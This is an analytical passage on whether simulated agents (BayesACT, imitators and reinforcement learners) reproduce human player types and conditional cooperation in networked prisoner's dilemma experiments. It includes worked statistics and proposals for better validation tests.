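According to the theory, people tend to choose actions with low deflection because these fit what others expect. In *A Socio-Psychological Approach to the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Jung (2016) gives the example of a babysitter, for whom feeding the baby has a deflection of 0.9 and beating it up has a deflection of 11.0.

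An early version of Heise's equations shows how this works in the game. It predicts how good the actor seems after the event, with every term on the right standing for a "goodness" rating:

impression of actor = −0.15 + 0.37 × actor + 0.55 × action + 0.07 × other + 0.25 × action × other.

By default, Jung and Hoey rate cooperating as "flatter" (2.1) and defecting as "abandon" (−2.3). A friend who cooperates with a friend then seems slightly better than a friend usually does (3.7 instead of 2.75), which adds 0.8 to the deflection. A friend who defects seems much worse (−1.8), which adds 20.6. Newer versions of the equation have many more terms but work the same way.

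When agents act on feelings alone, a friend cooperates even with a scrooge, and a scrooge defects against both friends and scrooges. An agent's default behavior therefore depends on its own identity and hardly on its partner's.

BayesACT adds uncertainty and reward to the theory. An agent does not know exactly who it or its partner is, so it holds a probability distribution over identities and updates it after each action. This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. The agent chooses by Monte Carlo planning. It simulates many possible continuations of the game, trying low-deflection actions more often, and then takes the action that earned the most in the simulations. With more time, it explores more high-deflection actions. In a shorter paper, *Computational Affective Model of Human Action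 in a Social Dilemma*, Jung and Hoey describe this as a smooth shift from social expectations to rational behaviour.

A BayesACT agent is given the payoffs in advance and uses its own model to estimate the value of its actions, whereas the Q-learning agent bases its estimates on payoffs from rounds it has played. During play, the BayesACT agent learns only who the players seem to be, and it learns this slowly under the default settings.

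The original BayesACT has only one partner, so Jung and Hoey merged each agent's neighbours into a single opponent whose action has the average rating of all their actions. If six of eight neighbours cooperate (goodness 2.1) and two defect (goodness −2.3), the agent observes one opponent whose action has a goodness of (6 × 2.1 − 2 × 2.3) / 8 = 1.0.

### The versions and the design

Jung and Hoey tested six versions of BayesACT, combining two sets of feelings with three planning times (0, 1 and 10 seconds). In the default set, each agent starts with a random mixture of good identities (friend, buddy, pal) and bad ones (scrooge, traitor, crook). The other set comes from a study in which 70 computer science students played the two-player game and rated themselves, their opponents and the two actions. The students saw less difference between the actions, rating cooperating 1.4 for goodness on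 average and defecting −0.7.

The labels combine D (default) or S (study) with the planning time, so BACTD0 has default feelings and no planning time. Jung calls agents with no planning time "myopic" because they do not look beyond their immediate situation.

The imitators follow a model by Daniele Vilone and colleagues. With probability q, an agent copies the last action of a randomly chosen neighbour. Otherwise, it copies the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. Jung and Hoey varied q from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, giving 11 versions, IM0 to IM100.

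Researchers disagree about whether people imitate in this way. The 2014 comparison found no more evidence of it in the Plön and Zaragoza data than in Madrid's, but *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports that people on small lattices copied more successful neighbours when they could see the payoffs, and did so more when the difference in payoffs was larger. Players in the three earlier experiments also saw their neighbours' payoffs, so a lack of this information does not explain the disagreement.

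Each simulation had 169 agents of the same version, who played for 60 rounds on a fixed network. There were three networks: a 13-by-13 grid and two random networks, with averages of 5.14 and 8.48 neighbours. There were also three sets of payoffs:

| Payoffs | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Jung and Hoey ran every version 20 times in each of the nine combinations of network and payoffs, for 3,060 simulations in all. Agents on the grid seem to have had eight neighbours, not the four Jung and Hoey describe, because mutual defection under the first payoffs pays 1 point per neighbour and imitators who defected over 99% of the time averaged 8.07 points a round.

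### The stratification condition

Jung and Hoey kept the pure types, applied the two-thirds rule to every other agent's overall cooperation rate and called the rest "mixed". The middle group has this neutral name because Jung and Hoey tested for moody conditional cooperation separately. A population is stratified if

Mixed > Mostly defectors > Pure defectors > 0, and

Mixed > Mostly cooperators > Pure cooperators > 0.

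Jung notes in the thesis that this inequality is an interpretation of the human results and that Grujić and colleagues never stated it.

The following shares, in per cent, are for the third set of payoffs on the sparser random network:

| Version | Pure defectors | Mostly defectors | Mixed | Mostly cooperators | Pure cooperators | Stratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACTD0 | 5.8 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 5.2 | Yes |
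| BACTD1 | 5.9 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 3.1 | No |
| BACTD10 | 6.3 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 20.1 | 1.2 | No |
| BACTS0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | No |
| BACTS1 | 0 | 0 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 0 | No |
| BACTS10 | 0 | 0.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| IM0 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 60.9 | 16.1 | No |
| IM50 | 3.9 | 70.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| IM100 | 0.2 | 38.7 | 52.2 | 8.7 | 0.1 | Yes |

BACTD0 met the condition in all nine combinations, and no other version of BayesACT met it in any. However, changing the payoffs amounted to repeating the same test, because an agent with no time to plan makes little use of them. In every combination, the mixed group made up between 30.8 and 31.8% of BACTD0 agents, and they cooperated in 49 or 50% of rounds. The margin in one combination was also only 1.1 percentage points over the mostly defectors, a gap that chance could easily create or remove among 3,380 agents.

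Planning breaks the pattern because it leads more agents to defect. The effect is stronger under the first payoffs, where one second of planning raises the share of mostly defectors to 52% on the sparser random network. On the grid, under the same payoffs, average cooperation falls from 50% without planning to 30% with one second and 25% with ten. These lower rates are much closer to the human level, so the agents that best match people's average cooperation don't reproduce the human mix of types. The result is also even less relevant to reinforcement learning, because the only version of BayesACT that does reproduce the mix is the one that pursues reward least.

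The variety among BACTD0 agents probably comes from their starting identities. Jung and Hoey gave each agent its own place on a range from "good" to "bad", and an agent that sees itself mainly as a friend will mostly cooperate from the first round. Lasting differences therefore don't have to develop through play, although Jung and Hoey call the stratification emergent and did not assign the agents to types.

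The results for the survey-based agents support this explanation. These agents seem to have drawn their identities from one common pool of ratings, and they behaved almost as if each cooperated at random with the same probability. In the combination shown above, BACTS0 agents cooperated in 69.5% of rounds, regardless of what they or their neighbours had just done. If 169 identical players each cooperated with that probability, chance would put between 63 and 73% of them among the mostly cooperators, depending on whether that type includes players who cooperate in exactly two thirds of rounds. The observed share was 66.7%.

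Among the imitators, only IM100 passed, in three of the nine combinations. All three were on the sparser random network, probably because some agents there had no neighbours. About 0.5% of agents are isolated in a random network of this size and density. With nobody to copy, they would repeat their first action for the whole game and count as pure cooperators or defectors. Pure types made up 0.4 to 0.6% of IM100 agents on this network and were absent on the other two.

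### The other four regularities

The next table summarises the remaining tests across all versions, networks and payoffs. Moody conditional cooperation has two rows because Jung and Hoey tested its two parts separately.

| Regularity and measure | BayesACT, default feelings | BayesACT, survey feelings | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network invariance: rounds without a significant difference between networks | 96.1% | 90.7% | 5.6% |
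| Declining cooperation | Little or no fall | Little or no fall | Usually falls to zero, sometimes rises |
| Defectors earn more: cases with a significant negative correlation between cooperation and earnings | 100% | 74.1% | 30.3% |
| Moodiness: cases with more cooperation after the agent's own cooperation | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Conditionality: cases with more cooperation when most neighbours had cooperated | 22% | 44% | 100% |

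BayesACT does well on network invariance, but this is almost inevitable for agents that barely react to their neighbours. The imitators score low partly because the test is so sensitive. With IM50 and the first payoffs, cooperation in the last round was 0% on the grid, 0.24% on the sparser random network and 0.03% on the denser one. The test counts this difference as significant, although nearly everyone defected on all three networks. When Jung and Hoey left out the sparser network, the share of rounds without a significant difference rose from 5.6% to 27.7%.

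BayesACT agents fail most clearly at reproducing the decline in cooperation. Where cooperation among them fell, it typically fell by less than five percentage points over the whole game. In one typical case, it went from 33% in the first round to 28% in the last. By contrast, cooperation among imitators often collapsed. Under IM50 and the first payoffs, it dropped on the grid from 51% to 3% in five rounds. Jung and Hoey suggest that BayesACT agents might retaliate sooner, and so show a larger decline, if they revised their view of other players faster. Jung and Hoey left the setting that controls this speed at its default value.

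The result on earnings follows almost directly from the payoffs. Under the third set, defecting pays one point more per neighbour than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. If agents choose without regard to their neighbours, defectors on the sparser random network should earn about 5.14 points more per round than cooperators, one for each neighbour. The gap for BACTS0 was 5.13 points. People also earned more by defecting, but this similarity is weak evidence that the agents reached that outcome the way people do.

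Among imitators, cooperators often earned more than defectors. With IM0 in the same combination, cooperators averaged 45.2 points and defectors 22.5. Copying tends to surround cooperators with other cooperators. Some entire simulations drifted towards cooperation and others towards defection.

### Who is in the middle group?

The human mixed group can be described as moody conditional cooperators only when its data are pooled. The results for BACTD0 do not show that its mixed group fits that description, even when pooled.

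BACTD0 passed the test for moodiness in all nine combinations. In the one shown above, agents cooperated 69% of the time after cooperating and 31% of the time after defecting. But these rates are pooled across agents, like the human ones, so they may not hold for any individual agent. Suppose half of a population always cooperates and the other half always defects. In the pooled record, cooperation would always follow cooperation and never follow defection, even though no agent reacts to anything. Lasting differences between BACTD0 agents would produce a weaker form of the same pattern.

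Jung and Hoey instead attribute the contrast with the survey-based agents to the larger difference between the default ratings for cooperating and defecting, which makes reactions stronger. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing each agent's choices separately after its own cooperation and after its own defection.

There is much less evidence that the agents respond to their neighbours. Jung and Hoey report that BACTD0 passed the test for conditionality in 44% of combinations, which would be four of the nine, but the full tables in Jung's thesis show only three. In four others, BACTD0 agents were significantly less likely to cooperate when most of their neighbours had cooperated. The effects in both directions were at most 1.4 percentage points, and were statistically significant only because each comparison covers almost 200,000 choices. BACTS1 passed the conditionality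 test in six of the nine combinations but never passed the test for moodiness.

An agent could pass both parts without being a moody conditional cooperator, because Jung and Hoey did not test whether agents respond to their neighbours mainly after cooperating themselves. Their imitators passed both parts in every case, which is unsurprising because they copy their neighbours.

The conclusions in the thesis and the paper differ, although the results are largely the same. In the thesis, Jung did not claim conditionality for BayesACT because the differences were often below one percentage point, and was cautious about stratification because only one version achieved it. In the paper a year later, Jung and Hoey credited BayesACT with four of the five human properties, including stratification and, in about two thirds of the cases they considered, moody conditional cooperation. The thesis's more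 cautious reading fits the numbers better, because no single version in its tables passes both parts of the test for moody conditional cooperation in more than three of the nine combinations.

### Other comparisons on networks

Other studies of agents in networked dilemmas use fewer types or different measures. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) uses three groups from human experiments: players who mostly defect, a few who mostly cooperate, and a majority of moody conditional cooperators, where "mostly" means with a probability above 0.8. With this mixture, the structure of the network neither promotes nor inhibits cooperation. The mixture was built into the model, so the study does not test whether agents would develop it.

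The more recent comparisons use language models. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people cooperated on fixed networks and with changing partners, but did not sort the players into types. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for types. It placed language models in the Zaragoza experiment and compared average cooperation, the spread of individual cooperation rates and the response to neighbours. The spread is in one way a better measure than the five types because it doesn't depend on where a researcher puts the cut-offs. But two populations can have the same spread and different shares of each type, so a direct comparison with BACTD0 would require sorting the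 individual records by the two-thirds rule.

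## Does passing the stratification condition make agents humanlike?

Passing the stratification condition is weak evidence that agents are humanlike. People passed it in only one of the three phases of the experiment it is based on, and agents that never react to anyone can pass it. Neither group reported the calculations below, which use only Grujić and colleagues' published counts and Jung and Hoey's published shares.

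### The human counts

The table applies the condition to the volunteers in Madrid. Each chain lists the mixed group first, then the "mostly" group, then the "pure" group.

| Phase | Defectors | Cooperators | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 125 > 26 > 15 > 0 | 125 > 2 > 1 > 0 | Yes |
| Control | 92 > 36, but 36 < 38 | 92 > 2 > 1 > 0 | No |
| Experiment 2 | 91 > 36 > 33 > 0 | 91 > 3, but 3 < 6 | No |

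The pass in experiment 1 depends on three people, two mostly cooperators and one pure cooperator. If the pure cooperator had defected in a single round, that group would have been empty and experiment 1 would have failed too. If we treat the players as independent, a repeat with 169 new people from a large population with the same shares of each player type would pass only about 27% of the time. Groups of cooperators this small would often be equal in size, in reverse order or empty.

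Jung and Hoey say the pure groups contain "very few" players. That fits the pure cooperators, but pure defectors made up 22% of players in the control phase and 20% in experiment 2.

The human counts behind the two failures use the "in any context" rule, whereas Jung and Hoey sorted their agents by overall cooperation rate. Sorting the raw human data by overall rate could change the results, and a rough calculation suggests that it would reclassify many people. Once cooperation in experiment 2 had settled at about 20%, the 169 players made about 34 cooperative choices per round. The six pure cooperators made six of these and the three mostly cooperators made about two or more. That leaves at most 26 for the 91 conditional cooperators, who therefore cooperated at most 28% of the time on average. A player with that overall rate would count as a mostly defector.

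In the control phase, three such moves from the mixed group to the mostly defectors would turn the failure into a pass, but 28 would turn it back into a failure. In experiment 2, 28 moves would add a second failure, since the mostly defectors would then outnumber the mixed group. But if four of the 91 had cooperated in more than two thirds of all rounds without doing so in every context, moving them to the mostly cooperators would produce a pass. Only the individual records can show how many people would change groups. The human result therefore depends on a few people and on a detail of the sorting rule.

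### Agents that react to nobody

In a hypothetical population, agents ignore payoffs, neighbours and their own past. Each agent has its own fixed probability p of cooperating in any round. These probabilities follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, whose symmetrical density, 6p(1 − p), peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

An agent with probability p cooperates in exactly k of n rounds with probability C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. Averaging this over all agents gives

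P(k) = 6 × C(n, k) × ∫ p^(k + 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k + 1) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. It equals (k + 1)! × (n − k + 1)! / (n + 3)!, and most of the factorials cancel:

P(k) = 6(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)].

For 60 rounds, this simplifies to (k + 1)(61 − k) / 39,711. Jung and Hoey's "mostly" types take the same action in at least 40 of the 60 rounds, so the shares are:

| Type | Cooperative rounds | Sum of (k + 1)(61 − k) | Share |
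|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defectors | 0 | 61 | 0.15% |
| Mostly defectors | 1–20 | 10,950 | 27.6% |
| Mixed | 21–39 | 17,689 | 44.5% |
| Mostly cooperators | 40–59 | 10,950 | 27.6% |
| Pure cooperators | 60 | 61 | 0.15% |

This mixture satisfies the condition, but whether a sample of it passes depends on how many simulations a researcher pools. A pooled sample of 3,380 agents, the number Jung and Hoey used for each result, would contain about five agents of each pure type on average and would pass about 99% of the time. A single simulation of 169 agents would contain an average of only 0.26 agents of each pure type and would pass about 5% of the time.

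The share of each pure type also depends on the number of rounds, n. It is 6 / [(n + 2)(n + 3)], which is 1.2% for 20 rounds and 0.015% for 200. An agent that cooperates with probability p = 0.05 can easily look like a pure defector in a short game but almost never does in a long one.

Even the wording of the two-thirds rule can decide the result. If the personal probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of cooperative rounds from 0 to 60 is equally likely. If "mostly" means at least two thirds, as in Jung and Hoey, 19 of these 61 numbers count as mixed and 20 as mostly defecting, so the population fails. If it means more than two thirds, as in the human study, 21 count as mixed and 19 as mostly defecting, so the population passes.

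The condition also treats cooperation and defection alike, so swapping the two throughout a data set would not change the result. People are far from symmetrical. In experiment 1, 41 volunteers were pure or mostly defectors and only three were pure or mostly cooperators. Among BACTD0 agents, the version of BayesACT with default feelings and no planning time, the two groups were almost equal, at 34.3% and 34.1% under the third set of payoffs on the sparser random network. A population with 34% mixed players, 33% mostly cooperators, 32% pure cooperators, 0.7% mostly defectors and 0.3% pure defectors would also pass, although only 1% of its members would be pure or mostly defectors.

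The condition is nevertheless quite strict by one standard measure. Selten proposed in 1991 measuring how restrictive a theory is by the share of possible data sets it can explain, as Liang (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. If all mixtures of the five types are equally likely, the mixed group is the largest in one case out of five. The "mostly" defectors outnumber the pure defectors in half of those cases, and the "mostly" cooperators outnumber the pure cooperators in half of the cases that remain, so only one mixture in 20 passes.

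But populations do not produce mixtures at random. If middling individual cooperation rates are the most common and rates become rarer towards both ends, the required order follows almost automatically, as long as the sample is large enough to contain the rare pure types. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) address a similar problem in economics by drawing hypothetical data only from cases that meet basic requirements, such as that people prefer more money to less. Here it would be reasonable to require that the hypothetical players at least have stable habits, and under that requirement a pass is no longer surprising.

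### How far apart are the mixtures?

Total variation distance measures how much two mixtures differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each type, so 0 means the mixtures are identical and 1 means they have no type in common. It is also the fraction of one population that would have to change type to match the other.

The differences between BACTD0 and experiment 1 are 3.1 percentage points for pure defectors, 13.2 for mostly defectors, 42.4 for the mixed group, 27.7 for mostly cooperators and 4.6 for pure cooperators. They add up to 91.0 percentage points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.46.

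The next table compares several populations with both fixed-neighbour phases of the human experiment. The BayesACT and imitator shares again come from the third set of payoffs on the sparser random network. BACTS10 is the BayesACT version with survey-based feelings and ten seconds of planning, and IM100 always copies a random neighbour. The coin-tossers are identical agents that cooperate with probability 0.5 in each of 60 rounds.

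| Population | Passes the condition? | Distance from experiment 1 | Distance from experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people in the other experiment | Only in experiment 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Identical coin-tossers | No | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| BACTS10 | No | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| IM100 | Yes | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Fixed probabilities, Beta(2,2) | Yes | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| BACTD0 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.36 |

All three artificial populations that pass the stratification condition are further from the people in experiment 1 than the two that fail. In both experiments, BACTD0, the only version of BayesACT that passes, is further from the people than agents that react to nobody.

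A small distance isn't enough to make agents humanlike either. The coin-tossers are close to experiment 1 only because the rule puts about 99% of them in the mixed group, where it also puts 74% of the people. They are no closer than any of the others to experiment 2, where fewer people were in the mixed group.

We can use a chi-squared test to check whether the human counts could have come from a population with BACTD0's shares of the five player types. The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the five types. With 169 players, we would expect 53.4 in the mixed group and 48.8 mostly cooperators, but experiment 1 had 125 and 2. These two types contribute 96 and 45 to a total of about 161, which is far above the usual 5% threshold of 9.5 for four degrees of freedom.

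This result is limited because the people and the agents played on different networks and for different payoffs. This probably matters little for BACTD0, because the network hardly affected how often BayesACT agents cooperated, and agents with no time to plan make little use of the payoffs. It could matter more for IM100, which met the condition in only three of the nine combinations of network and payoffs.

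The test also assumes that players are independent, but players on the same lattice influence each other. This dependence would bring 161 below the threshold only if it were so strong that the 169 players provided no more information than about ten independent ones. That seems unlikely because many volunteers hardly responded to their neighbours, but a single lattice is not enough to rule it out.

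### A better test

A more convincing test would have six steps:

1. Have people and agents play the same game, and sort both by the same rule.
2. Measure the distance between the two mixtures, and resample whole groups to find out how uncertain it is.
3. Measure how much groups of people differ from each other, which limits how close agents can be expected to get.
4. Put null agents through the same procedure. These are agents with a simple rule that leaves out the behaviour in question.
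5. Check separately how individuals respond to others.
6. Predict what people do in a treatment that played no part in fitting the agents.

When agents and humans play the same game, differences in payoffs, neighbours or the number of rounds cannot create or hide a difference in their behaviour. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle. It rebuilds published experiments with their original instructions and conditions, runs language-model agents through them, and analyses the agents' individual answers with the same statistical tests that the original study used on the human ones.

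The sorting rule needs testing before researchers apply it to agents of unknown type. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* recommends simulating data from an agent with known settings, such as a learning rate of 0.2, and checking that the analysis recovers them. For player types, a researcher could apply the rule to agents built as conditional cooperators, defectors and coin-tossers. If the rule labels the coin-tossers as conditional cooperators, as the rule from Madrid would, the label does not show that an agent responds to others.

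When a clustering program defines the player types, it should find them in the human data first. Clustering people and agents together could create types that exist mainly because of the agents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a game in which companies race to develop AI and choose a safe or an unsafe action in each round. It divides 341 human participants into four groups, then assigns each language model's play to one of those groups. However, this method puts every agent in a human group, even if the agent plays like no human participant.

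### Measuring the distance and its uncertainty

A distance measures how far a population of agents is from the human mix, while the stratification condition produces the same result for a near match and for a population with hardly any defectors. But a distance reported without an uncertainty interval can be misleading, because it would have been different with a different sample of people.

The interval should come from resampling whole groups. With 15 groups of people and 20 simulations, for example, the researcher draws 15 groups and 20 simulations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the distance. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Resampling whole groups prevents one unusual group from counting as many independent pieces of evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* likewise treats the whole race as the independent unit, because each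 decision depends on what happened earlier in that race.

Liu and colleagues resample individual participants instead. This works when people answer questions alone, but would usually make the interval too narrow when they play together. The Madrid experiment had only one lattice per phase, so it doesn't have enough lattices to resample. The Plön group's 15 sessions would be a better basis for this step.

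The lack of a significant difference between agents and humans does not show that they behave alike. Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, studied a game in which players give, keep or take tokens to become popular. They compared 60 simulated societies with 15 human games on 11 measures, including inequality and reciprocity. For their best agents, a combined test gave p = 0.486, which they interpret as a somewhat close fit. But we would also expect a p-value that high from a test with too few games to detect a moderate difference. These agents were clearly more consistent from one round to the next than humans were, which the combined test did not detect.

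An equivalence test avoids the problem by requiring positive evidence of a match. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses one to check whether fitted models reproduce the behaviour of the groups they describe. The researchers simulated 2,000 data sets of the same size as the real one and set a margin of ±0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated differences fell within the margin, as not reproduced if fewer than 2.5% did, and as undecided otherwise. A small sample is therefore likely to leave the result undecided rather than lead researchers to call the agents humanlike.

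### How close could anyone get?

Agents should not have to match one group of people more closely than another group of people would. If two independent samples of 169 people came from a population with the shares in experiment 1, the distance between them would average about 0.05 to 0.06 by chance alone. The distance between experiments 1 and 2 is 0.20, even though the same people played in both, probably because of what they had learned in between.

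The right standard of these two numbers depends on the claim. An agent meant to represent beginners should come about as close to experiment 1 as a second group of beginners would. If the claim is only that the agent falls within the range of human behaviour, 0.20 is more reasonable, though still a generous limit because it includes the effect of experience.

Liu and colleagues estimated the highest score an agent could be expected to reach on the size of experimental effects, given the noise in the human data. They simulated pairs of human replications with the sampling error of the original studies and compared the two in each pair. On their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the human pairs averaged 0.928 and the best agent scored 0.265, so noise in the human data cannot be the only reason the agents scored badly. But the calculation assumes that replications differ only through sampling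 error, so the true limit is lower if the effects also vary between populations or laboratories.

### What should the agents have to beat?

Testing null agents shows how much of a match can occur without humanlike behaviour. *Investigating biocomplexity through the agent-based paradigm* describes the general approach, which is to compare rival theories, including null theories, by whether they reproduce the observed patterns. If a null theory reproduces a pattern as well as the proposed theory does, the pattern is not evidence for the proposed theory.

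The choice of null agent matters a great deal. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compare language models' predictions of human answers with a baseline that gives every answer the same probability:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / baseline's distance from people).

A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. Ten of the 45 models tested scored below 0. For the five player types, this baseline would put 20% of players in each type, at a distance of 0.54 from experiment 1. Measured against it, BACTD0 scores 16, IM100 scores 43 and the coin-tossers score 54. The baseline is too weak for this purpose because the coin-tossers beat it so easily.

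Skaggs and Crandall used a stronger baseline. Their random agents gave, kept and took tokens in the same proportions as people but otherwise allocated them at random. On a different distance measure, which can exceed 1, these agents were 18.8 from the human games, while the best model was 3.4 from them. The gap shows that the model captured more than the overall frequency of each action, and it is better evidence for the model than the p-value.

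A measure that Liang calls completeness combines the null agents with the human limit:

completeness = (null agents' error − model's error) / (null agents' error − lowest achievable error).

If we use the fixed-probability agents as the null and the 0.20 between the two human experiments as the lowest achievable error, IM100 has a completeness of about 0.4 for experiment 1 and BACTD0 about −0.4. If we use the coin-tossers instead, both are negative. The same result can therefore look respectable or poor depending on which null agent a researcher reports, so it is best to include several and judge the model against the strongest.

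### The response to other players

Matching the human mix of player types is weak evidence that agents respond to others as people do. The same people played the control phase and experiment 2, and the type shares in the two phases are only 0.04 apart. Yet conditional cooperators who had just cooperated reacted to cooperative neighbours in opposite ways in the two phases.

Pooled response rates can also mislead. The fixed-probability agents would pass the moodiness part of Jung and Hoey's test purely because some of them cooperate more than others:

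- Cooperation after cooperation: average of p² / average of p = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%
- Cooperation after defection: average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%

If the personal probabilities follow a Beta(0.85, 0.85) distribution, which has more agents near 0 and 1, the rates become 69% and 31%. After rounding, these match BACTD0's rates for the network and payoffs used here. The pooled rates therefore give no reason to think that BACTD0 agents do anything more complicated than follow fixed probabilities, though they don't prove that the agents work this way.

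The remedy is to measure how each individual's behaviour changes with whether it last cooperated or defected, and with how many of its neighbours cooperated. Researchers can then compare the distribution of these individual responses between agents and people.

In statistics, *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) similarly suggests comparing a model's simulated data with real data on features or subgroups that the model did not include, and looking for "severe tests", which a misleading model would probably fail. In ecology, *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Many mechanisms could produce such cycles, so researchers also need to know how the cycles change with the weather, latitude or type of predator. The mix of player types is likewise a single pattern that lasting personal differences,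 moods and imitation can each produce.

Separate checks also matter because agents can pass one and fail another. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, human winners chose the unsafe action 16 percentage points more often than losers, and the difference among the models was similar, at about 20 points. But people were clearly more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, while several models showed this tendency only weakly or in reverse. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models predict the human average more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but underestimate how much people differ.

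### Predicting a new treatment

A model with enough adjustable settings can fit one mixture of types. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives an example from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. A language model told to offer between $6 and $9 may reproduce human offers perfectly when the sum is $20, but it can't follow that instruction when the sum is $5. Holding back half of the $20 data for testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same instruction fits both halves, so the test has to use a different game.

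For their main test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had built their agents months earlier from a few related games. On average, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people took as the same language model without the special instructions. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole collection.

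A good test for the lattice would be to fit agents to experiment 2 and use them to predict the control phase, in which everyone gets new neighbours after each round. The agents should keep almost the same mix of types but change how they respond to their neighbours. The fixed-probability agents would reproduce the mix but not the change in responses, as would any agent that cannot tell whether it will meet the same neighbours again. However, the volunteers played the control phase before experiment 2, so part of the difference between the two may come from experience.

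Passing also means little if the agents can match almost any mixture of player types. To check for this kind of flexibility, Fudenberg and colleagues fit a model to randomly generated data as well as to real data. A researcher could similarly generate several hundred mixtures and see how closely the agents can match each one by changing their settings. Jung and Hoey tested more versions of the imitators than of BayesACT, so the imitators had more chances to pass by luck.

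Predicting new treatments requires a lot of data because each treatment counts as only one observation. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) forecast average cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and lengths, but had data on only 30 game structures. Its forecasts also depended heavily on predicting the first round correctly, since players tend to continue as they began. An agent that starts at the wrong level of cooperation can therefore fail this step even if it responds to others as people do.

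### What the ordering is still good for

An ordering of types is useful as a quick filter. It requires only published counts, and it makes some sense even when the games differ too much to compare exact shares. It would reject a population in which everyone defects, and also the coin-tossers, who scored well on the distance measure. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* distinguishes models that demonstrate a general feature from those that explain a mechanism or make quantitative predictions. If the aim is only to demonstrate that an artificial society can contain several lasting types, the stratification condition is a reasonable check.

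If the condition is to be used as a filter, though, human players should at least pass it. A less fragile version would group pure cooperators with mostly cooperators and pure defectors with mostly defectors, then require more mixed players than defectors and more defectors than cooperators. The human counts satisfy this in all three phases: 125 > 41 > 3, 92 > 74 > 3 and 91 > 69 > 9. IM100 would pass with 52, 39 and 9%, while BACTD0 would fail because it has more defectors than mixed players. Because this version is based on these same human counts, it would need a test on other human experiments before anyone relied on it.

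## Can simple trial-and-error learning produce conditional cooperation?

Simple learning can produce the pooled pattern of conditional cooperation. A player who never looks at the neighbours' choices can still seem to respond to them, because they affect the player's payoff, which in turn affects the player's next choice. A player who cooperates when most neighbours do too gets a high payoff and becomes more likely to cooperate again. A player who defects among cooperators gets an even higher payoff and becomes more likely to defect again. To an observer who recorded only the choices, the player would seem to return cooperation after cooperating but not after defecting, which is roughly the moody pattern from Madrid.

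### The learning rule in numbers

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated such players with a form of aspiration learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955. Each player has a fixed aspiration level A and is satisfied if the payoff exceeds it. The player also has a probability p of intending to cooperate, which changes after every round. The size and direction of the change depend on the stimulus s:

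s = tanh[β × (average payoff per neighbour − A)].

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and β sets how sensitive the player is to payoffs. The new value of p then depends on what the player just did:

| Last action | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p) × s | p + p × s |
| Defected | p − p × s | p − (1 − p) × s |

The game had payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each player had four neighbours. One example is a player with p = 0.5, A = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

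In round 1 the player and three of the four neighbours cooperate. The average payoff is (3 × 3 + 0) / 4 = 2.25, so s = tanh(0.4 × 1.75) = 0.604. The player is satisfied, and p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.604 = 0.802.

In round 2 the player cooperates again, but all four neighbours defect. The payoff is 0, so s = tanh(0.4 × −0.5) = −0.197, and p falls to 0.802 − 0.802 × 0.197 = 0.644.

If the player had defected in round 1 against the same neighbours, the average payoff would have been (3 × 5 + 1) / 4 = 4. That gives s = 0.885, and p would have dropped to 0.057. The next table shows p after round 1 for every number of cooperating neighbours:

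| Cooperating neighbours | p after cooperating | p after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

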